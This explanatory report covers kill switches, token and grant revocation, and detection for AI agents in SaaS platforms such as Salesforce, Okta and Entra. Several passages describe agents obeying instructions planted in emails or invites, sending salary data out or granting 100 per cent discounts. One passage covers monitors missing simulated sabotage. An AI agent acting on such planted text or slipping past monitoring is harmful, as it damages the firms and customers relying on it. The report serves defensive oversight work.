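# Stopping AI agents inside SaaS platforms: kill switches and the revocation of sessions and credentials

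## How an agent acts inside a SaaS platform and where it can be stopped

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on its own servers and that customers use over the internet. Much office work now happens on SaaS platforms, including email, file sharing, and the customer relationship management (CRM) systems where sales departments keep their contacts and deals. Firms have begun to connect AI agents to these platforms. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or programming interfaces. If a user types "push the Hansen deal to next quarter and let them know", the agent can change the record and send the email without a person doing either.

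The agent may misread its instructions or act on text that an outsider planted in an email. The firm's security team then has to stop it, often without being able to read what it is sending. The team can still end the agent's session, revoke its credentials or disable its account. How well this works depends on where the agent runs and whose identity it uses.

In a SaaS platform, a "kill switch" is a command that stops one deployed agent by ending its run, its sessions or its access. The underlying language model keeps running for everyone else. The term has a larger scope in the US AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the systems themselves, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

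### Three arrangements

The SaaS vendor may run the agent itself, inside the same cloud that holds the customer's data. Salesforce, best known for its CRM, does this with Agentforce, and ServiceNow, whose platform handles IT and service requests, does it with Now Assist. The agent's identity depends on how it is configured. Salesforce's agents for employees run under the login of the person they are helping and are limited to that person's permissions, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*. A firm can also run a Salesforce agent as a dedicated "agent user", an account that has no password and that nobody can log in with, as Salesforce's *org create agent-user* explains. In ServiceNow, the agent by default takes on the identity and roles of whoever invoked it, but a firm can assign it a fixed "AI user" instead, for instance when the agent needs rights that the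 employee lacks. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes both options. When an automated trigger starts the agent, it runs in a system session that isn't tied to any individual user.

The vendor can read everything a vendor-hosted agent sends because it runs both the agent and the database, while the customer sees only what the vendor chooses to show. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop an agent embedded in business software.

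An outside agent runs outside the platform and calls its programming interface over the internet. Many such agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. An outside agent may use an employee's identity or one of its own. When Anthropic's Claude calls the MCP servers that Salesforce hosts, it acts as the signed-in user and not through a shared integration account, according to Salesforce's setup instructions (*Step 2*). The companies that operate the agent and the platform both handle the request body, which carries the content, in readable form. The customer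 has a readable copy only if it runs the agent on its own machines and saves each request before encryption.

Finally, an agent can drive a browser in which an employee has already signed in, opening the platform's ordinary web pages, clicking and typing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, gives OpenAI's Operator as an example and warns that such agents bypass every authorization control built for programming interfaces. The agent acts entirely under the employee's identity, so the platform receives what look like the employee's own clicks. According to the paper, it is nearly impossible to tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

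This arrangement may also give the customer the best view of the content. The text passes through the browser in readable form, and if the browser runs on a laptop the customer manages, monitoring software on the laptop can capture it. The customer can then read the message but still not know whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the agent's vendor runs the browser on its own remote machine, the customer loses this view of the content too.

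### One request from sign-in to effect

An employee might connect Claude to Salesforce and ask it to change a deal's closing date. An administrator first has to enable Salesforce's MCP server, which is off by default, and register Claude as an "external client app". The registration specifies which software may start a sign-in and where Salesforce sends the employee afterwards.

The employee signs in on Salesforce's own page and approves the connection. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another without handing over a password. Salesforce then records a permission, called the *grant*, for Claude to obtain credentials on the employee's behalf. The grant has a scope, which limits the kind of access, and it can last after the employee closes the browser window.

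Based on the grant, the platform issues an *access token*, a credential that the agent sends with each request and that usually expires soon. Under OAuth, the agent may also receive a *refresh token*, which lasts longer and is used only to get the next access token. Agents need refresh tokens more than most software does, because a long task may continue after the first access token expires, and nobody may be available to sign in again. A *session* is the period in which the platform treats successive requests as coming from one signed-in user or agent. Salesforce (2026) ties the session on its hosted MCP servers to the individual employee's account.

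The runtime, the software around the model, then supplies a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the model produces a structured call that specifies the tool, the deal and the new date. The runtime attaches the access token and sends the request. Salesforce checks the token and checks that the employee's permissions allow the change. The design of the token check largely determines how fast a revocation takes effect. Salesforce then writes the new date to the record, at which point the action has taken effect. The result goes back to the model, which picks its next action.

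Surapani and colleagues point out that the component that chooses the action, the person who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate entities. Ending the model's run and revoking the token are therefore separate actions, and different companies may control them. If a third party operates the MCP server, that server also needs its own authenticated connection to the CRM. South notes that MCP does not yet fully standardize this connection, so developers often design their own. A customer who cuts off the agent's access to the server therefore does not necessarily revoke the credential that the server uses on the CRM.

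Everything in this example happened under the employee's name. This is common, and it causes problems later because, as South reports, logs often don't distinguish an agent's call from the user's own action. Salesforce partly solves this. According to its *Security Best Practices*, calls through its hosted MCP servers are logged under the user but carry a category that administrators can filter on. Salesforce also strongly recommends giving each agent product its own client app, one for Claude and another for ChatGPT, so that administrators can control and audit them separately.

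A cleaner solution is an *agent identity*, a directory account that belongs to the agent rather than to any of its users. In Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, an agent identity has no password or key of its own. Instead, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent made from it. A token can name only the agent, when it works on its own, or it can name an employee as the subject and the agent as the actor. South calls the second form delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, where only the user is visible to the service. Microsoft also lets a firm record a sponsor for each agent identity, the person or group accountable for it, so the security team knows whom to call during an incident.

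Unattended work is another reason to separate the agent's account from a person's. *Agent identity*, documentation from the workplace search and agent software company Glean, points out that a scheduled agent with its own credentials does not depend on a person's token, so it does not fail silently when that token expires. This also makes the agent harder to stop, because it is no longer interrupted when an employee leaves or signs out.

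One hypothetical example is a sales assistant built this way, an outside agent with its own agent identity. It changes CRM records and sends mail at 20 actions a minute, and it has one scheduled job that runs every night.

### Why the customer may see only metadata

During the day, the security team at the sales assistant's firm might see a new log line every three seconds. Each line would give the assistant's identity, the time, the word "update" and a record number, but might not show that the update set a discount of 90 per cent. In that case the team has only metadata, the facts about a request, without the request body.

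One cause is that traffic from a cloud-based agent never crosses the firm's own network, where the firm could inspect it, for example by decrypting it at a proxy. When a user adds a custom connector to Claude, Anthropic connects to the remote server from its own cloud, whether the user is on the website, the desktop application or the mobile application. The request travels encrypted from one vendor's servers to another's. Even if an employee uses the desktop application on an office laptop connected to the office network, the change to the CRM comes from Anthropic's machines.

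The platform also receives less information about the user. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* explains that the company does not forward IP addresses, user IDs or other metadata about end users to MCP servers, and that OAuth is the only way for a server to identify individual users. An investigator trying to trace a request to a particular laptop by its network address will find the AI vendor's address instead. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can communicate from the user's own machine, where the user's firm has more data to examine.

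With a vendor-hosted agent, there may be no network traffic to intercept, because the agent and the records sit in the same cloud. The customer then depends on the audit log, but a log line like the one above can record that an agent changed a field or sent a message without including the new value or the message's text. Vendors have a security reason to omit such details. Surapani and colleagues observe that a complete log may contain the full task, retrieved personal data and details of the tokens, which makes the log itself a high-value target.

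The customer owns the data, so an administrator with the right permissions can still open a changed record or read the sales assistant's sent mail. But the administrator sees these effects only after they have happened, and the assistant produces 1,200 of them an hour.

### Where a stop is possible

Two kinds of control can interrupt the path from sign-in to effect. *Inline blocking* checks each proposed action and can refuse it before it takes effect. A *downstream control* stops the agent from making more requests after some have begun to reach the platform. The table shows this path in order for an agent that uses tokens.

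| Point on the path | What a stop does there | Who can usually act | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's run | Ends the loop in which the model picks its next action | The operator of the agent | Downstream |
| Issue of tokens | Denies the agent its next access token | The customer's administrator, through the identity provider or the platform | Downstream |
| The proposed tool call | Holds or refuses one action before the request leaves | The operator, or a human approver | Inline |
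| A gateway in front of the platform | Refuses one request because of its content or destination | Whoever runs the gateway | Inline |
| The platform's token check | Refuses every request that carries a revoked token | The platform, after the customer orders revocation | Downstream |
| The platform's permission check | Refuses an operation outside the account's rights | The platform, under the customer's settings | Inline |

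The platform's token check is a downstream control even though, like inline blocking, it happens before the action takes effect. It determines only whether the agent may still make requests, so the result is the same for a harmless update as for a ruinous one. Inline blocking requires evaluating the particular action. Teams that see only metadata end up relying on downstream controls because they can use them without knowing what is in the next request.

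But they come too late to prevent what the agent has already done. Surapani and colleagues write that monitoring after execution supports an audit but cannot prevent irreversible effects. The firm can restore a CRM record that the sales assistant changed, but it cannot recall an email the assistant sent once a customer has read it.

Inline blocking is also difficult, even for a party that can read the request body. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the mail service can detect a valid token and an external recipient, but without more information about the task, it must either refuse all external mail or let this message through. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but the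 agent's software may be able to route a call around it. A check at the platform is harder to avoid but usually has less information. ServiceNow's supervised mode adds a check close to the model by requiring human approval before a tool acts, but nobody can sensibly approve 20 actions a minute for a whole working day.

Most of the controls in the table don't apply to a browser agent. It has no grant or token of its own to revoke, and its clicks don't pass through a gateway built for the programming interface. The firm can shut down the agent's software if it controls the machine, or it can end the employee's session, which also locks the employee out. The sales assistant is easier to stop on its own because it has a separate identity, which the firm can disable while the sales department keeps working.

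## Deciding to stop an agent when only its activity records are visible

A security team that sees only metadata has to infer harm from the pattern of an agent's requests. An activity record gives the identity, time, operation and object (such as a deal or a folder), and usually the network address that the request came from. The team can count records to find out how much the agent is doing and how many of its requests the platform refuses. For each of these facts, the table gives one harm that would stand out and one that would look like normal work, using the hypothetical sales assistant as the example.

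| Fact in the records | Harm that would stand out | Harm that would look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An assistant that the firm retired last month signs in again | The current assistant obeys an instruction planted in an email |
| Time | CRM edits at 3 a.m., when no job is due | A wrong edit at 11 a.m. |
| Network address | Requests from a hosting company the firm has never used | Misuse through the AI vendor's usual cloud |
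| Operation | The assistant's first deletion | An update that sets a discount of 90 per cent |
| Object | The assistant opens the payroll folder | The right customer's record, with a wrong closing date |
| Volume | An export of 50,000 contacts in ten minutes | One email that tells a customer what a rival pays |
| Error rate | Hundreds of refusals as the assistant tries records it may not open | A harmful request that its permissions allow |

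Metadata is useful for detecting harm that changes an agent's pattern of activity, such as a bulk export. It doesn't reveal a false or insulting sentence in an ordinary email, because the agent still sends its usual number of emails to the usual kinds of people. Better statistics on the same records would not help, because they don't include the text of the email.

Sometimes an agent causes harm just by repeating its work. A badly configured trigger can make a ServiceNow agent process the same incident five or more times a day, across dozens of records, for several days, and the customer pays for every run. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that looks for this repetition, which requires only a count of how often each record triggered each agent.

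A staged case shows how much a team can recover from real records, and how much work it takes. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, had an agent with its own user account post a message with a link in Microsoft Teams, then traced it through the logs. The Teams audit record contained the sender's account, the time, the channel and the link, but not the text of the message. Luckily, a team can check the link against lists of malicious sites. The record also didn't identify the sender as an agent, and the network address in it belonged to Microsoft.

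Graeber found the address the request had actually come from in a second log, which covers calls to Microsoft's programming interface. That log also records the response code and the size of each response, from which a team could calculate an error rate or notice a large download. Only a third log, of sign-ins, showed that the account belonged to an agent and linked it to the agent identity behind it. All three logs included the same identifier for the access token, so their entries could be matched. A team that has not collected the logs in advance, or does not know which fields match, would have to work this out during the incident.

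### How late the evidence arrives

The records also take time to reach the team. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection looks for signs of compromise in Entra accounts. Microsoft says detections the service makes during a sign-in take 5 to 10 minutes to appear in the reports, while those it calculates afterwards, called "offline" detections, take up to 48 hours.

At 20 actions a minute, the sales assistant would complete 100 to 200 actions in the shorter period. In 48 hours, it would complete 57,600 if it worked continuously, or 19,200 if it ran only during two eight-hour working days. These actions would all happen before the team orders a revocation, which also takes time.

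Faster detection exists for other kinds of trouble. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that reports findings in near-real time for agents that run on Google's own agent runtime. The service looks for events such as malicious programs and attempts to break out of the agent's container, not for mistakes such as sending a customer the wrong price.

Logging delays differ between platforms and between logs on the same platform, so a firm should measure its own. It can have the agent make a harmless change at a known time and record when the entry appears in the security team's monitoring tool. The test should cover every log the team would need to combine to identify the agent, because the team can't know which agent to stop until the entry in the slowest log appears.

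People who receive the agent's work can sometimes notice a problem before the logs reveal it, because they can read the work itself. In Graeber's staged case, the investigation began when a user reported the Teams message as suspicious, almost 24 hours after it was sent. Because the case was staged, that delay is weak evidence of how quickly real users would react. But the report would still have arrived well within Microsoft's 48-hour limit, and it concerned the message's content, which the audit record left out.

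### Finding the agent behind the account

Suppose an employee's account changes 300 deals in 15 minutes. The employee may have made a bulk edit, an agent may have acted for the employee, or a thief may have the employee's password. Each case calls for a different response. Disabling the account would be a mistake in the first case and excessive in the second.

Microsoft describes acting on behalf of a signed-in user as the most common way for agents to get access. The token identifies both the agent and the user, so a careful investigator may be able to find the agent in the records. Blocking the agent automatically is harder, because Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token, applies its policies to the user and not to the agent. An entry in *Conditional Access*, a running list of changes to Microsoft's documentation, states that selecting an agent identity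 in a policy does not cover this traffic. A firm that writes a rule to block its risky agents could easily assume, wrongly, that the rule covers all of them.

Agents that have their own user accounts, like the one in Graeber's case, are easy to miss for a different reason. A policy for an agent identity doesn't apply to the user account attached to it, and a policy for "all users" doesn't either, so the firm has to select these accounts separately. Their sign-ins also appear in a log for users, while Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that the records of agent identities have the same format as those of ordinary applications. An analyst who searches only one of these logs may conclude that the agent was idle.

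Some requests never involve Entra. An agent that uses an API key, a fixed secret that works like a password for software, bypasses Conditional Access. Microsoft adds that when calls to an agent don't pass through Entra, there is no sign-in risk to calculate and no way to tie the audit records to a specific user. This matters for other vendors' SaaS platforms, because if the CRM issues the sales assistant's tokens itself, Entra may have no record of the assistant's thousands of edits there.

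Shared identities cause a simpler problem. If ten agents with 20 actions a minute each use one account, the log contains 200 actions a minute. If one agent doubles its activity, the total rises by only 10 per cent, which could look like normal variation. If the team does notice, it can disable only the shared account, which also stops the other nine agents. AdminDroid, which publishes guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, advises firms to give each AI tool its own identity for these reasons. Microsoft is moving in this direction with agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents. In September 2026 it began automatically migrating those without an Entra agent identity, according to *Conditional Access*.

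### Microsoft Entra's risk signals for agents

Entra ID Protection is an attempt to automate the judgement that an agent has gone wrong. It builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections:

- The agent targets resources that it does not usually access.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach resources for which it has no authorization.
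- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky.
- Its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft.
- An administrator has confirmed that someone has compromised it.

The last one records a decision that a person has already made, so it can't help anyone decide. The fourth depends more on the user's behaviour than the agent's. The first three use the agent's activity, but none uses the text of a message or the new value of a field.

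Counting sign-ins is also a weak substitute for counting actions. An agent can make many requests with one token, so it could send a flood of emails without causing a spike in sign-ins. In Graeber's case, the agent signed in about 25 minutes before it posted the message, and it could have posted many more with the same token.

A deeper limitation is that Microsoft defines its general risk levels of low, medium and high by how confident it is that an unauthorized party knows the account's credentials. An agent that obeys a planted instruction uses its own valid credentials from its usual location. AdminDroid lists such attacks among the ways an agent becomes high-risk, but notes that they give the agent no new permissions. Entra could detect the attack only if the instruction sent the agent somewhere unusual.

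As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation marked all six detections as offline. Microsoft uses "offline" elsewhere to mean calculated after the sign-in, and it probably means the same here. If so, the detections work, but the 48-hour limit applies to them. Datadog quoted the same statement in July and took it as a reason to doubt that the feature was fully switched on.

Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) announced general availability of the product from early July 2026. In August, however, AdminDroid found that the report listing risky agents was still labeled "preview".

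Detection alone doesn't stop an agent. Microsoft calls ID Protection and Conditional Access "operationally inseparable" because the first supplies the signal and the second acts on it. Microsoft offers a policy template for blocking high-risk agents from all resources, but it starts in report-only mode, which only logs what the policy would have done, and it leaves out agents' user accounts. The signal may take up to two days to arrive, and Entra normally evaluates the policy only when it issues or refreshes a token, so AdminDroid's description of the
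 result as blocking "in real time" is too generous.

Microsoft has a separate risk score that does use content. Microsoft (2026) said in a May answer on its community forum that its insider-risk product assesses an agent's responses, the data it accesses and what it shares. A customer then asked where to find the indicators behind the score. The product may catch some of what sign-in records miss, but only where Microsoft can read the agent's work.

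### Automatic and human triggers

Once a signal arrives, either software or a person can trigger the stop. ServiceNow automatically disables an agent when the number of repeated activations passes a set threshold. The security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026 that an authorized administrator must trigger. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a Trust3 AI product that allows both, with an automatic stop when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

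Automation can stop an agent sooner than an analyst can. If an analyst takes half an hour to respond to an alert, the sales assistant completes another 600 actions, and on a Saturday afternoon the delay may be much longer. But harmful agents are rare, so even a good detector will mostly stop harmless ones.

Imagine a firm with 1,000 agents, where one agent-day in 10,000 is harmful (an agent-day is one agent's work for one day). The firm's detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of harmful agent-days. It also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones by mistake. The expected numbers per day are:

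- True stops: 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.90 = 0.09
- False stops: 1,000 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

If the firm stops every agent that the detector flags, it will stop about ten harmless agents a day and one harmful agent every 11 days, so only about one stop in 112 will be correct.

A more sensitive detector would barely change this, since even a perfect one would raise the true stops only from 0.09 to 0.1 a day. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of the stops to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one in roughly 11,000 harmless agent-days. The firm could try to reach that rate by requiring two different signals before a stop, such as high volume and a new resource. But these signals are not independent, since a legitimate end-of-quarter export might well set off both.

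The result also depends on how common harm is. During an active attack on the firm's agents, perhaps one agent-day in 100 is harmful. The same detector would then make 9 correct stops and 9.9 false ones a day, so nearly half would be correct. It could make sense to keep automatic stops off in ordinary times and switch them on during an attack.

The 90 per cent in this example is probably optimistic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports on Anthropic's automated monitoring for sabotage and other misbehaviour by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic tested the monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten monitoring trials. Half of the attacks were never detected in any of the trials, and only 8 were detected every time. Finding sabotage by a model is a different task from finding a misused sales assistant, so these results don't carry over directly.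 But Anthropic was monitoring its own model, and a customer with only metadata has less information.

### Alerting, restricting and suspending

How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on how the firm responds. Suppose an analyst spends 15 minutes on each alarm and reaches a decision half an hour after it goes off. Until then, the firm can let the agent continue, restrict it by blocking exports and external email, or suspend it completely.

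| Response while the analyst decides | Daily cost of ten false alarms | What a harmful agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2.5 hours of analysts' time | 600 actions of any kind |
| Restrict | The same, plus 5 agent-hours without exports or external email | Up to 600 actions, but no exports or external email |
| Suspend | The same, plus 5 agent-hours without any work, and the effort of restarting | Nothing, once the suspension takes effect |

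Compared with an alert, suspension delays about 6,000 harmless actions a day (ten agents with 600 actions each) and prevents an average of 54 actions by harmful agents (0.09 × 600). Suspension is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful action does over 110 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. Emailing the price list to a competitor easily does that much harm, while a wrong closing date that the firm can correct probably doesn't. This favours starting with a restriction on the actions that nobody can undo.

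MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, argues that a response should rarely be all or nothing. Its "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator stop one agent instance while healthy agents keep running. In Entra, a firm can set policies by risk level and by resource, such as blocking medium-risk agents from email and high-risk agents from everything.

The firm can replace the invented numbers with its own by running the policy in report-only mode, which records decisions without acting on them. If 1,000 agents run this way for 30 days, the firm can count how many it would have stopped and check whether they had done anything wrong. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would find about 300 false alarms. The trial would be much less useful for measuring sensitivity, because it would include only about three harmful agent-days. The firm would have to stage its own attacks to measure that.

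How an analyst closes a false alarm affects later alarms. According to Microsoft, marking an agent "confirm safe" directs the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" can clear the alarm without stopping the system from flagging such activity again. An analyst who confirms everything as safe will get fewer false alarms, but the system may then miss a real attack that looks similar.

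False stops can also make the next decision harder. Microsoft warns that disabling all agent identities may push teams to use ordinary application identities, which are less transparent. Frequent false stops could have the same effect on a smaller scale, as departments try to keep their agents running. The security team would then lose the separate identities that help it find the right agent.

### Is stopping the agent the hard part?

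Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer and co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, thinks the attention to kill switches is misplaced. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he accepts the comparison of a kill switch to a brake but objects that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". In his view, the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

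The vendors reply that they also sell detection. CrowdStrike says its switch builds on what its monitoring product already records, including what an agent is told to do, what it communicates and what it executes. The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents* reports a claim by CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, that the company can kill agents that leave their guardrails while running. ServiceNow also combines detection with control. Its product can pause, redirect or stop an agent, and in a stage demonstration a simulated alert flagged an attack through planted instructions (Fortune, 2026).

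This is a fair answer for an agent on a machine that the customer controls, where CrowdStrike's software can observe both instructions and actions, so the team has more than metadata. It is a weaker answer for an agent in a SaaS vendor's cloud, where the customer can't install such software. CrowdStrike's announcement also gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, and a demonstration with a simulated alert can't supply one, so a customer can't tell how often the product would stop harmless agents.

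## Choosing what to disable or revoke

A team that stops an agent has to choose how much to switch off. The agent may carry on by another route if the team switches off too little, but switching off too much interrupts people who had nothing to do with the incident. Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at ServiceNow, gives two examples in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026). An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. An agent should lose its access if it is allowed to offer discounts of 10 per cent but gives 100 per cent after someone plants an instruction in its input.

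Pitre adds that a team needs to know which business processes depend on an agent before stopping it. ServiceNow sells software that maps these dependencies, so this is partly a sales argument, but the map matters. An agent that drafts a weekly summary can be off for a day without much harm, but if a team stops one that approves refunds, somebody has to take over the queue.

### From one session to every agent

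The table lists the possible actions, roughly from narrowest to widest. The "shared template" is an object such as an Entra blueprint.

| Action | What stops | What can continue | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | Requests in that session | Sessions on other platforms, and a new session if the agent can still sign in | The employee, if the agent shares their session |
| Revoke one token | Requests that carry that token | The agent's work with other tokens, including any it obtains with a refresh token | Any other software that uses the same token |
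| Remove a grant | New tokens for one agent acting for one user on one platform, and sometimes existing tokens too | The agent's work for other users and on other platforms | Nobody, though the user loses the agent's help |
| Disable the agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Requests with tokens it already holds, or with API keys | Everyone who relies on that agent |
| Disable the shared template | New tokens for every agent made from it | Requests with tokens those agents already hold | Everyone who relies on any of those agents |
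| Suspend the user | The employee's sign-ins, and new tokens for agents acting as that employee | Agents with identities of their own | The employee, from all their work |
| Block all agents | New tokens for every agent that the policy covers | Requests with existing tokens, and agents that use API keys or ordinary application identities | Every team that uses an agent, including the security team |

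Revoking an access token achieves little on its own. When the platform refuses the token, the agent's runtime may treat it as expired and use the refresh token to get a replacement. The sales assistant might miss an action or two and then continue. The team has to revoke the refresh token as well, or remove the grant that both tokens came from.

Removing the grant is often the best narrow way to stop an agent that acts on behalf of one employee. In *Revoke access*, the identity software company Descope demonstrates this in its own product with a fictional claims agent. An administrator removes the agent's grant for one employee, which invalidates the three active tokens issued under it and ends the open sessions. The agent's client ID, which identifies the software to the platform, stays in place, so another employee could still grant it access later. Other platforms may leave existing tokens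 valid, so a firm should test each platform it uses.

The security team can only revoke a grant it knows about, and employees can connect agents without telling anyone. Okta, an identity provider, offers a browser plugin that monitors the firm's managed browsers for new OAuth grants. According to Okta's *Manage AI agents*, the team can then revoke the grant or register the agent.

One sign-in can create several sessions, which complicates revocation. An employee who signs in through Okta has a session with Okta and separate ones with the CRM and the mail service. Okta's *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) explains that clearing the Okta session does not clear the others. Universal Logout lets an administrator end sessions and revoke tokens from one console across the connected applications that support it. As of November 2026, Okta also had an early-access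 feature that lets an outside identity provider trigger Universal Logout.

Suspending an employee's account doesn't stop an agent that has its own identity. Suspension makes more sense for a browser agent on a machine the firm doesn't control, because the only other option may be to end the employee's session and hope the agent can't sign in again.

### The procedure in Okta

Okta for AI Agents lets a firm register agents and issue them short-lived tokens. When Okta (2026) announced the product in March, it promised that customers could "instantly revoke access". The post announcing general availability, also by Okta, called deactivation an "instant kill switch". A support article from Okta, as it stood in June 2026, is more modest. It describes a manual procedure with three steps:

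1. Deactivate the agent's record. On the AI Agents page of the Admin Console, open the menu beside the agent and select Deactivate.
2. Deactivate the linked application, which connects employees' sign-ins to the agent.
3. Deactivate the associated authorization server, which issues access tokens for the resources that the agent uses.

After step 3, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but it can keep working with the tokens it already holds until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately.

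According to Okta's *AI agents*, an inactive agent can't authenticate or connect to resources, so step 1 might be enough to block new access. However, Okta notes elsewhere that deactivation leaves the agent's credentials and user sign-on settings unchanged, so the procedure needs the other two steps to close the routes that these settings leave in place. Because the credentials survive, the team should replace the agent's private key before reactivating the agent if someone may have copied the key.

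Step 3 can also affect more than one agent. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Okta's product announcements, includes an October update that lets a firm place several MCP servers behind a single authorization server. This saves work during setup, but if the sales assistant and a finance agent share an authorization server, disabling that server stops both from getting new tokens. The firm should find out which agents share an authorization server before an incident happens.

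If an agent misuses only one tool, an Okta administrator can deactivate just the resource connection for that tool. For the sales assistant, this could mean cutting off email but leaving the CRM connected, which a team might want while an analyst investigates. Deactivating a single key is less useful, because Okta allows it only when the agent has at least two. Okta's *Update AI agents* states that an agent must always keep one active way to identify itself.

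Since June, Okta has moved some settings for agents created before release 2026.08.1. Settings for employee sign-on are now on a "User access" tab, and settings for other software are on a "Machine access" tab. The old links still work, but administrators can't edit the old user-access settings. Someone following the June instructions may therefore have to look elsewhere for the linked application.

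SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reported in September 2026 that a planned kill switch would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. That would remove the main weakness of the three-step procedure. The switch doesn't appear in Okta's early-access list from late November or in the updates that Releasebot collected from September to mid-November. Those updates do include session revocation for agents that serve a firm's customers, but that is a separate product. Until Okta confirms that the kill switch has shipped, a firm should assume that it has to revoke existing tokens separately. It can check by deactivating a test agent and trying its old token.

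### The procedures in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two approaches (a tenant is one organisation's own directory). An administrator can disable a particular agent identity or blueprint, or use Conditional Access to block whole categories of agents. To disable one agent:

1. Sign in to the Entra admin center as at least an Agent ID Administrator.
2. Go to Entra ID > Agents > Agent identities.
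3. Select the agent and choose Disable.

The steps for a blueprint are the same, except that the administrator goes to "Agent blueprints". Disabling prevents new tokens but keeps the object and its metadata in the directory, where investigators can still examine them. If the agent has its own user account, the team should disable that too, because Entra stores it as a separate object.

Whether to disable the identity or the blueprint depends on what went wrong. Disabling the sales assistant's identity is enough if the assistant misread an instruction, but probably not if someone may have stolen its credentials. The credentials belong to the blueprint, and the security firm Compass Security found when testing Entra's agent objects that a thief who has them can act as any of the blueprint's agents.

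Compass Security also found that a blueprint's representative in the tenant, the "blueprint principal", could always create new agent identities, which can inherit its permissions. If the team disables only the sales assistant's identity, a thief could create another under the same blueprint. Compass Security spent only about two weeks on this research and warns that the product is changing quickly, but the risk comes from keeping the credential on a shared object. If the team suspects theft, it should disable the blueprint and replace its credentials, even though this stops every agent made from it.

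If an outside vendor supplies the agent, the customer has to ask the vendor to replace the blueprint's credentials, because the vendor keeps both the blueprint and the credentials in its own tenant. The customer can still disable the blueprint principal and the agent identities, which are in the customer's tenant.

#### The three Conditional Access blocks

Conditional Access covers more agents with each action. Microsoft offers three policies, which differ in whose requests they block:

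| Policy | Include under "Users, agents or workload identities" | Target resources | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block agent identities | All agent identities | All resources | Agents with their own user accounts, and agents acting for a signed-in employee |
| Block agents' user accounts | All agents acting as users | All resources | Agents that use only an agent identity |
| Block users from signing in to agents | All users | All agent resources | Agents that work unattended, and calls from one agent to another |

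To create one, a Conditional Access Administrator goes to Entra ID > Conditional Access > Policies, selects "New policy", names it, enters the settings from the table, and selects Block under Access controls > Grant. Microsoft's instructions are to create the policy in "Report-only" mode, so the administrator has to switch it on before it blocks anything.

A firm should create all three policies in advance, run them in report-only mode and check which agents they would have stopped. During an incident, someone then only needs to switch a policy from report-only to on. This also reduces the risk that a tired administrator chooses the wrong category and blocks every employee from an important resource. The policies require an Entra ID P1 licence.

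The team can use the blocks without knowing which agent is at fault, which it would need to know to disable one. The blocks also apply to identities created after the policy takes effect, which would help if a thief were creating new agents. The administrator can remove a block without re-enabling each agent separately. But the blocks stop everyone's agents. Microsoft warns that its own Copilot Studio and Security Copilot agents may fail, along with an agent that helps administrators improve their Conditional Access policies, so a security team could switch off some of its own tools in the middle of an incident.

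Even all three policies may miss some agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, registered agents as ordinary applications. Entra applies the same rules to these agents as to other applications, so a block on agent identities doesn't affect them. Microsoft's September 2026 migration of Copilot Studio agents should reduce their number, but the firm still needs a list of those that remain.

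#### Why deletion is a poor emergency stop

Deleting a blueprint to stop its agents leaves their identities and user accounts in place until Entra cleans them up in a background task. According to Microsoft, hours or days can pass before that task runs.

The agents may still be unable to get new tokens during this period, because they need the blueprint to sign in. But Microsoft doesn't guarantee this in its description of deletion, so relying on deletion in an emergency is risky. Disabling the blueprint is the documented way to stop activity temporarily.

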